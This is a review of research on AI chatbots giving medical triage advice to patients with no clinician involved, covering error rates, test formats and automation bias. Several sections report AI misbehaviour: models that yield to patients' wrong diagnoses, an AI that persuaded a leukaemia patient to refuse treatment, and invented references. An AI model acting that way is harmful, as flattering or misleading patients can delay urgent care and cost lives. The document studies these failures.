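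In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, anchoring had no detectable effect. The chatbot under-triaged 15 of 112 patients with a remark and 20 of 112 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that strong medical signs outweigh what friends say. That may be true of ChatGPT Health but not of every model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements, in which a delay could be deadly for the patient. Claude recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark but in only one of the eight with a remark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. The difference for Claude is large, though the numbers are small and each variant was run only once.

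The other variations made no significant difference, but the chatbot under-triaged too few clear cases to establish whether it treats black and white patients alike. The data are compatible with black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times white patients' odds of being under-triaged.

### Confidence scores and crisis banners

Patients can't use ChatGPT Health's confidence score to judge whether to trust a particular answer. It gave an average confidence of 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong. The gap disappeared when the team compared answers to the same vignette, so it seems to reflect the difference between easy and hard cases.

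The team also checked when ChatGPT displayed its "Help is available" banner, which links to an American suicide crisis line. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 conversations. In one scenario it appeared every time when the message contained only symptoms and never when the message also included normal laboratory results, although the patient's risk was the same. The paper says the banner appeared more often for patients who had not thought of a method (23 of 96 conversations) than for those who had (16 of 96). But all the appearances in each group came from a single scenario, so the banner was erratic, but there is little evidence that it tended to favour patients at lower risk. The chatbot's written advice was more reliable, under-triaging the patient in 1 of 64 answers to the clear psychiatric cases.

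### The Macquarie replication

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, suspected that the test's format had caused some of the errors. Patients do not usually limit a chatbot to a single-letter answer or forbid it to ask questions. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so the team tested general-purpose models through the companies' interfaces for software developers.

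Their first study used 17 new scenarios, which AI models had written under a doctor's direction, to compare the exam-style format with ordinary patient messages that the model could answer in its own words. The study tested five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the right advice 64% of the time in the exam format and 70% in the ordinary one.

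Changing only the form of the answer to the asthma case had the biggest effect. The team tested each model 25 times with each form. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered in prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
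| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models therefore sent the patient to hospital when they answered in their own words, but usually or always chose a less urgent option when they answered with a letter. In the first version of the paper, which reported only this study, the team blamed the format rather than the models' ability. But the team had written its own cases, including a ketoacidosis patient who was much more obviously ill than the original one, and its main comparison changed several things at once.

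The second study corrected these faults and reached a different result. The team gave six models the 60 original vignettes in their plainest variant, with no reassuring remark and no obstacle to care. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, and the other four models were unchanged. The team used both the original message and a version that an AI model had rewritten in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor with emergency experience checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. D was the only right answer for four of the 60 vignettes, which described the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements.

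| Message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Prose | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. The models looked safer when they had to choose a letter, the reverse of what the first study found. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim does not hold in general, and they changed the paper's title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability".

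The 17% and the original 52% cover different sets of messages, so they are not directly comparable. The fair comparison with 17% is ChatGPT Health's result in the plainest variant, where it under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, or 25%. One error in four answers is too little evidence to show that ChatGPT Health did worse than the other models.

The asthma vignette with measurements is a better comparison, where the raised carbon dioxide gives the strongest grounds for calling the case an emergency. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of the vignette's 16 variants in the exam format. The six models that the Macquarie team tested got the plainest variant right all 12 times in the same format, so the format cannot explain the difference. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and it may have been worse at this case than the larger or later ones.

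### Why prose is hard to score

When a chatbot answers with a single letter, the answer needs no interpretation, but a paragraph of advice has to be matched to a letter first. The Macquarie team used two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do the matching. They told both to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

The typical prose answer to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results was to check blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up in this condition) at once, see somebody that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. No letter on the scale fits this advice, because C allows a wait of up to two days and D means going now, without checking anything. The judges often chose C, which counted as under-triage. Yet a patient who has ketoacidosis and follows the whole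 answer will go to hospital, because he will either find high readings or be unable to test.

The same answer could also fail him. He feels sick and may read no further than "be seen today", and his meter may have a flat battery. A bare instruction to go now is harder to misunderstand. The C is therefore too harsh if the patient follows every step, but about right if he doesn't. Whenever the judges marked a prose answer to a rewritten message as under-triage, the answer received a C. None told an emergency patient to wait for weeks or stay at home.

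The judges also disagreed with each other. For the second row of the table above, both scored the same 24 answers to the emergency vignettes. One judge rated 46% of the answers as under-triage and the other 25%, and the published 35% is the average. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, one judge found that one answer in six recommended emergency care, and the other found that five in six did.

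The Macquarie team then asked a doctor to review 24 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to score. On the 15 most contested, the doctor's view of the right urgency matched the original answer key only six times. The doctor rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, and did not think the asthma patient clearly needed to go to an emergency department immediately. The answer key is particularly open to question for the vignettes without measurements, which were made by deleting the measurements from fuller versions. The right answer was left unchanged even where the deleted figures were the best evidence of danger. But this was one doctor reviewing a small sample chosen mostly for its difficulty, whereas the three doctors behind the original key had agreed closely with each other. The disagreement is a reason to doubt the exact rate, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe.

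### Why the true rate is still unknown

Neither team let a chatbot finish a consultation. Of the Macquarie team's prose answers, 60% made the decision to seek urgent care depend on information the model hadn't been given, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. In real use the patient could reply, and the advice might change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same answers to its questions. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field, but they haven't run it.

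Chatbots might make these errors more or less often with real patients' messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their 52% figure is probably a lower limit because their vignettes were complete and well organised, whereas real patients leave things out. The Macquarie team reply that real patients also answer questions. Both arguments are reasonable, and only a test with real or realistic conversations can show which effect is larger.

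The Macquarie team also asked for a fresh answer in each format instead of scoring the same advice in both. Some of the difference between 21% and 50% may therefore come from the advice itself, and the results can't separate this from differences in how the judge scored it.

Testing a model through a developer interface can also miss how a product behaves, because a company can add its own hidden instructions. The Macquarie team added a long instruction to reason like an experienced front-line clinician and choose one of four levels of care. GPT-5.3 Instant got 90% of the vignettes right with this instruction, against 87% when it only had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82% to 67%. The team ran the instruction only once per case, but a change of 15 percentage points suggests that a product could be noticeably safer or more dangerous than the model inside it.

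OpenAI responded to the ChatGPT Health study by saying that it welcomes independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners. It added that it continuously updates the model. The objection about typical use is fair, and the journal's reviewers and the Macquarie team also raised it. However, OpenAI is best placed to answer it, because it has users' conversations. When the journal's editors asked the Mount Sinai team for data on actual use, the team replied that none were available. Like any test result, the 52% describes the product as it was when tested, in January 2026. A user in December cannot assume that an update has fixed the asthma advice unless somebody tests it again. The team plans further tests, including of children's care, the safety of medicines and languages other than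 English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

### Two studies from April 2026

Two papers from April 2026 report failure rates of 50% and more than 80%, but neither figure measures how often chatbots give ordinary patients dangerous advice.

The higher one comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a JAMA Network Open study led by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. The researchers gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went through the stages of a consultation, from listing the possible causes (the differential diagnosis) to choosing tests, naming the final diagnosis and planning treatment. At each stage, the researchers counted an answer as a failure unless the model selected every right option and no wrong ones. For the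 list of possible causes, the failure rate often exceeded 80%.

This is a very strict standard. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85 multiplied by itself ten times), so its failure rate will be about 80%. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. All of the models also reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham. The failure rate doesn't separate dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, since a list that leaves out a heart attack and a list that includes one unnecessary possibility both count as failures.

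Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. Their scoring does not test this directly, because a list of possible diagnoses can also be wrong by being too long. The results are still relevant to people who ask a chatbot about a new symptom at home, because they have no examination findings or test results. The models did best once they had that information and worst at the stage before it.

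The researchers did all testing and analysis in 2025. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search where they could, so the newer models could probably have done better. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some models may have been trained on them. The study did not compare the models with doctors.

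The 50% figure comes from Tiller, Marcon and colleagues' 2026 BMJ Open paper, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. In February 2025, they asked five chatbots 50 questions each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

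The researchers chose topics that attract misinformation and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Many of the questions also had little to do with illness. Examples in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) include whether 5G causes cancer and whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which is a concern because people often ask chatbots such questions.

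The chatbots tested were ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, according to Hedrih. They were already old when the paper appeared, so the 50% is a poor guide to what a user would meet at the end of 2026. Inaccurate references have persisted, however. Tiller and colleagues found that no chatbot could produce a fully accurate list of references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a later test of questions about the skin condition, found that ChatGPT-5.2 still invented between 18% and 50% of the references it gave. An invented reference doesn't make the advice wrong, but it takes away one of the few ways a lay person could check it.

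The rosacea paper also summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues that comes closer to measuring danger. They rated 5% of Claude's answers to patients' requests for medical advice as unsafe, compared with 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama. Unsafe answers can be ordinary. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, mentions chatbots that recommended giving water to infants, which can dangerously dilute the salt in a young baby's blood, and one answer that called heartburn probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

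### Tests of newer models

Even the tests published in November 2026 cover models whose makers have since released better ones. The most useful of these is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), which tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on patients' questions about breathing and the lungs. Each model gave 150 answers. The share that advised less urgent care than needed was 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1.

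The rates were higher for the 50 answers about high-risk patients, at 8%, 16% and 22% in the same order. The researchers classed about a quarter to a half of these errors as severe. Unlike the four-letter test, this one allowed for acceptable answers that didn't match the key exactly and separately recorded the few answers that made no clear recommendation, so it should be less likely to count reasonable advice as an error. However, ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is only four answers out of 50, so its true rate on such questions could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

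A narrower November test, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, asked four chatbots about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers found no such errors from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity and judged none of the answers potentially harmful. An error about a wrist ligament is rarely life-threatening, so the low rate of harm here is little evidence that chatbots give safe advice about chest pain or asthma.

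The table puts a model and a date to each of the main figures.

| Test | Model | Date | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 | Tested February 2025 | Answer could lead to harm or useless treatment | 50%, of which 20% "highly" problematic |
| Rao and colleagues | 21 models, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro | Analysed during 2025 | List of possible causes not fully correct | Often over 80% |
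| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) | Tested 9–11 January 2026 | Asthma attack or ketoacidosis under-triaged | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health (model may have changed) | Tested 27 January 2026 | Classic emergency under-triaged | 0% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published 2026 | Asthma attack or ketoacidosis under-triaged | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
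| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | Published November 2026 | High-risk respiratory patient under-triaged | 8%, 16% and 22% |

The last row is probably the best available guide to current chatbots, although it covers only one branch of medicine and newer models have since been released. Suppose 1% of 10,000 users had a serious condition, as in the earlier example. If a chatbot under-triaged those 100 users at the same rates as these three under-triaged high-risk respiratory patients, it would under-triage between 8 and 22 of them. At the 52% rate that made the headlines, it would under-triage 52.

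## Why do diagnostic errors do more damage when no clinician is involved?

Wrong advice causes harm only if the patient believes it and stays at home because of it, and the illness gets worse with delay. A patient alone with a chatbot has no clinician to prevent or catch the error. A clinician can make some errors less likely by examining the patient and asking better questions, and can catch others before the delay causes harm.

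### No examination

A chatbot can't press on a stomach or listen to a chest. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, adding examination findings and test results to the clear-cut cases raised the share of correct advice from 55% to 78%. Most of that gain was in mild illnesses. The added information did not reduce under-triage in the two emergencies, so the study doesn't show that missing information caused those errors.

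Missing facts make diagnosis worse. *MedClarify* (2026), which describes a system that asks follow-up questions, hid one type of information at a time from published cases, such as symptoms or laboratory tests, and the models' accuracy fell. An examination also reveals things that nobody thought to mention. A nurse can see that a vomiting patient is breathing fast and deeply, which suggests ketoacidosis, even if the patient blames last night's dinner.

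### What patients leave out

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes four cases, including the vomiting patient. Each case opens with a vague, misspelt message that sounds harmless or gives very little information. The vomiting patient first blames food poisoning, and only later mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped injection, odd breathing and a plan to go to sleep. The researchers sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or medication.

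In those runs the patient eventually revealed the diabetes, whatever the model asked. The researchers therefore repeated two of the cases with a simulated patient that answered only what it was asked. The diabetes came out in one of three ordinary runs, and in none of the three runs where the model was told to ask the most important questions before advising. Yet every model recognised the danger and called for urgent care once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the models had the medical knowledge but failed to ask the question that would have let them use it.

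This demonstration was small, with one run per model and condition, and Hua and colleagues stress that the final advice was usually cautious. All three models immediately gave warnings and asked questions when a patient wrote "chest hurt". The risk seems greatest when the first message sounds harmless and the patient stops reading after the advice on bland food.

Clinicians also have trouble with incomplete histories. *MedDialBench* (2026) cites research in which 60% to 81% of patients admitted withholding relevant information from them. But a patient who knowingly withholds something may reveal it by hesitating, or the clinician may find it in the notes. A patient who doesn't know that diabetes matters will leave it out without meaning to. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the typical danger of triage without a clinician is a plausible, confident answer that ends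 the assessment before anyone has ruled out the serious possibility.

### Emergencies that take time to show

Some emergencies are obvious from the start, while others become clear only as the patient gets worse. ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke in its test but missed most of the asthma attacks.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise their judgement as a triage nurse's interview goes on. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated the patient's urgency on a five-level scale at five points in each conversation. The test used 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians. Agreement with the correct rating scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones.

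When given the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and adding more of the interview did not significantly improve their scores. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint lowered the scores, but deleting later exchanges hardly changed them, so the diagnoses were in effect settled after the first four utterances.

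The researchers then let the models and three expert clinicians choose when to commit to a rating, using the same 50 simulated conversations. The clinicians tended to wait for later answers and scored about 0.9, while the best model scored 0.3. When asked, the models could find the warning signs later in the conversation. But in the four models where the researchers could measure it, the probability the model assigned to the correct rating fell as the evidence came in.

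An interview lasts minutes, but an asthma attack can worsen over hours, and neither this experiment nor the ChatGPT Health test followed a patient for that long. A nurse can recheck a patient in a waiting room, but a chatbot can reassess someone at home only if that person returns and describes what has changed. Even then, the reassessment helps only if the model gives the change enough weight.

### Agreeing with the patient

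People often consult a chatbot with a diagnosis already in mind, and language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in nine models and 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described symptoms, received a list of likely diagnoses, and then insisted on a wrong one for three messages without offering any new medical facts. On average, the models adopted the wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 23% of conversations. One model did so in half of the conversations about a disease the researchers had invented.

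The newest models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are the free models that people are most likely to use. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. But GPT-5.6 Luna dropped its original first choice in 42% of all these conversations, usually for a third diagnosis that neither side had started with. Both models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style cases. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for a product that uses it.

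When a simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed, the models adopted that belief in 43% of conversations. They gave way less often to a simulated patient who wanted a less frightening diagnosis. A grievance against doctors therefore seems to sway the models more than a wish for reassurance does.

Older models were much easier to mislead. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) found that a patient's mistaken theory cut accuracy by between 7 and 39 percentage points, and the weakest model did no better than guessing. *When conviction outpaces evidence*, published in November 2026, points to a more direct route to harm. As users sounded surer that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), without giving better evidence, three models endorsed the idea more often and directed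 them to appropriate care less often.

The sixth case, which Manoranjan and colleagues retell from The New York Times, is that of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. In 2025 an AI system convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son contacted two of the doctors who wrote a study the system had cited. Both contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment. By the time he agreed to it, it was too late, and he died of the cancer. No one knows how much longer he would have lived with prompt treatment. He had an oncologist throughout, so the case also shows that a clinician's ability to prevent harm is limited once a patient stops believing her.

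### Patients unlike those in the tests

A test score applies to patients like the ones in the test. According to figures that Manoranjan and colleagues collected, OpenAI's older o3 model answered 93% of questions from one set of medical licensing questions correctly but named the right diagnosis in only 51% of a set of published case reports. Part of the gap is due to the difficulty of the case reports, since doctors tend to publish cases that puzzled them. Still, a high exam score is weak evidence that a model will correctly diagnose someone with an unusual illness.

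Tests also leave some people out. Manoranjan and colleagues removed the 16% of examination cases in which the patient was under 12, unconscious or too impaired to describe the illness. That was sensible in an experiment about conversation, but in ordinary life a parent or daughter may well type the question for such a patient.

*Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care* (Mooghali, Stroud and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 145 publications on AI for heart disease. A quarter of them warned of unequal care. For example, a system trained on unrepresentative patients may give worse advice to patients unlike them. Most of the 145 were reviews or opinion pieces, so this is more a widely shared worry than a measured harm. A clinician can at least recognise an unfamiliar kind of patient and call a specialist.

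### What lay users do with the advice

Without a clinician, the last check on wrong advice is the user's own judgement. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot, five of which contained wrong advice. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each piece of wrong advice accurate. The figure was 36% for a headache with disturbed vision and 27% for chest pain. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was wrong without having a clinician check, so the percentages are rough.

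An earlier experiment found less resistance. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reported that lay people rated an old model's inaccurate answers about as highly as doctors' answers and often said they would follow them. But *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot than a doctor. Nearly all of this research measures what people say they would do rather than what they actually do.

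*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial that came closer to a real decision. Each of 600 people received one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and treatment at home, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada. The table shows the share who chose correctly.

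| Right answer | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 64% | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| See a doctor | 83% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Treat at home | 13% | 37% | 16% | 8% |
| All cases | 53% | 65% | 55% | 54% |

Ada on its own solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so its users were somewhat less accurate than the software. ChatGPT made no difference overall because it made people more cautious, which helped in emergencies but hurt when they could have stayed at home. The emergency percentages are uncertain because they imply only about 22 people in each group, and neither improvement was statistically significant.

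Of the 65 participants who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, 22 gave up the right answer, or about one in three. The paper's figures for people who corrected a mistake after seeing good advice are inconsistent, because it counts 170 such people in the Ada group, where only about 141 started out wrong.

The trial was easier than real use in one respect, because participants saw a finished result and didn't have to describe any symptoms. In real use, missing information would cause more errors. The trial took place in March 2024, but a newer version of ChatGPT might not have changed the results much. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 versions without users and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best version was right 74% of the time.

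The trial's researchers also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools. When the advice confused them or contradicted what they already thought, they tended to decide to see a doctor. This tendency helps protect users, but not when a wrong answer is clear and matches what they already believe, which is the kind of answer sycophancy produces.

### Nobody follows up

In a survey reported in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Discussing it usually helps. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that patients rarely sided with the AI when a doctor disagreed with it. Most asked the doctor to explain or saw another doctor. Riley was therefore probably unusual. More often, a patient reassured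 by an AI does not see a doctor who could disagree with it.

A diagnostic error can last longer when no clinician is involved. A doctor who sends a patient home can ask them to come back if their symptoms persist, and may hear from the hospital if they collapse. A chatbot's developer usually hears nothing, and the next person with the same symptoms may get the same wrong answer.

### From errors to injuries

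A calculation shows how these causes combine. Every input in it is invented.

| Step | Invented input | People per day |
|---|---|---|
| People ask about a symptom | One query each | 1,000,000 |
| They have an emergency | 1% | 10,000 |
| The chatbot under-triages them | 10% | 1,000 |
| They follow the advice | Half | 500 |
| The delay injures them | 5% | 25 |

That is 25 injuries a day, or about 9,000 a year, from a system that gives the right advice in 90% of emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three recent models under-triaged 8% to 22% of high-risk respiratory cases. Using those rates in place of the assumed 10% would give between 20 and 55 injuries a day. In the German trial, one in three people abandoned a right answer, and people with no firm view of their own would probably follow the advice more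 often, which suggests that "half" is not absurd. The 5% is a pure guess. If each of the last three inputs were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total could be as low as 3 injuries a day or as high as 200.

A clinician can lower the 10% by examining patients and asking what they left out, and the 5% by ringing the next day, so that a delay lasts hours instead of days. But her largest effect may be to stop wrong answers from reaching patients. If clinicians reviewed every answer first and caught 80% of the 1,000 errors (another invented figure, set below 100% because clinicians miss things too), 200 would get through and the injuries would fall from 25 to 5. At five minutes a query, the reviews would take more than 10,000 clinicians working eight-hour days. Much of the appeal of unsupervised systems is that they avoid that cost.

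The table also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If a 10% error rate means that each emergency has a one-in-ten chance of a wrong answer, asking again would catch most of the mistakes. If it means that the chatbot always gets the same tenth of emergencies wrong, such as one pattern of asthma, asking again would not help. A doctor with a mistaken idea about asthma endangers her own patients, but a model with the same fault endangers everyone who describes that kind of attack to it, in every country where it is used. Mooghali and colleagues cite warnings that flawed algorithms could cause harm on a massive scale, and that the risk is greater when nobody checks the output.

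A second chatbot may not help either. The six models that Srirag and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the correct rating. However, the developer can correct a shared fault for everybody at once if someone finds it.

### Compared with no care at all

The calculation includes what goes wrong after people consult a chatbot but leaves out what they would have done without one, and many would have seen nobody. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. *CARE-Bench* also cites a study of Microsoft's Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening, when most doctors' offices are closed. The same argument comes up inside health services. *Ethical and legal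 considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops on a test for a disorder of the oesophagus in Britain's overstretched National Health Service, where one participant said, "We need to seriously consider the risks if AI is not used."

Software doesn't need to be very accurate to triage better than unaided lay people, who get 47% to 62% of cases right, according to research summarised in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*. That study tested a symptom checker on real cases that health services had triaged wrongly, and the software got 91% right. This shows that software can catch some of the mistakes people make, but it can't show that the software is better than a nurse, because the researchers chose only cases that people had got wrong.

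In the worked example, suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 people with an emergency would have stayed at home if they had received no advice. That proportion is close to the third of participants in the German trial who failed to recognise an emergency before they saw any advice. If delay injures 5% of these 3,000 people, 150 people a day would be harmed without a chatbot.

If all 10,000 consult the chatbot and half follow whatever it recommends, the outcome changes for both groups. Of the 3,000 who would have stayed at home, 2,700 get the right advice and 1,350 of those go to hospital. Of the 7,000 who would have gone anyway, 700 get the wrong advice and 350 of those stay at home. The number at home falls from 3,000 to 2,000, and injuries fall from 150 to 100. The chatbot prevents about 68 injuries and causes about 18. The other 7 or so of the original 25 injuries would have happened without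 it.

On these assumptions, a chatbot reduces injuries whenever the share of people who would have wrongly stayed at home without it is larger than its under-triage rate. This result depends on people following advice to stay at home and advice to go to hospital equally often. They may follow advice to stay at home more often, since staying at home is free and is usually what they hoped to be told to do. With these numbers, though, the benefit would disappear only if they followed it almost four times as often as advice to go to hospital.

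The argument from lack of access is therefore strong, but it applies to some users much more than others. Bowen Wan had an appointment with her doctor, the man with double vision had just had a heart procedure, and Riley had an oncologist. For them, the fair comparison was with the care they already had, and a chatbot that drew them away from it could do better only by being right when their doctors were wrong. For people who can't get care, the benefit depends on what the chatbot recommends. It can help someone treat a mild illness at home, but correct advice to go to hospital won't save a person who can't reach a hospital or pay for one.

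## Does a supervising clinician catch the machine's mistakes?

A supervising clinician catches some of a machine's mistakes, but clinicians also make many of their own. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites two estimates for the United States. Singh and colleagues estimated that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 12 million adults a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year.

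Singh's team combined three studies of medical records. One used a computer search to find patients who had come back unexpectedly soon after a primary care visit, and the other two looked for late diagnoses of bowel and lung cancer. Doctors read the records and counted an error wherever the information already available should have led to an earlier or better diagnosis. The error rate was 5.08%, or about 12 million people if applied to all American adults. The team thought about half of these errors could cause harm. The rate may be too high because a reviewer who knows how the illness turned out may find the early clues more obvious than they were. It may also be too low because a record doesn't show what the doctor failed to ask.

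Newman-Toker's team started from diseases instead of visits. For dangerous conditions such as stroke and sepsis, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss and by the share of missed patients who die or are left disabled, then scaled the result up to all diseases. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of the total. An error in any of these inputs changes the estimate, and more cautious assumptions lowered it to about 549,000 deaths and disabilities. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* likewise cites a figure of over half a million. Emergency doctors criticized a similar extrapolation from 2022, in which Newman-Toker's group estimated that misdiagnosis in American emergency departments kills about 250,000 people a year. They objected that the death rate came from a single death in a Canadian study of about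 500 patients.

Even if the true numbers are half as large, clinicians miss a great deal. But neither estimate measures how many of those errors a machine would have avoided, or how well clinicians would spot the machine's errors.

### Automation bias

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and Sánchez reviews several medical experiments on it. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient's care depended on the radiologists' ratings.

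Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to give a warning. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% when they worked unaided on a set of cancers that the software had missed. With the software, median sensitivity was 39%.

Doctors have similar trouble with a chatbot's advice, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The group given the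 errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

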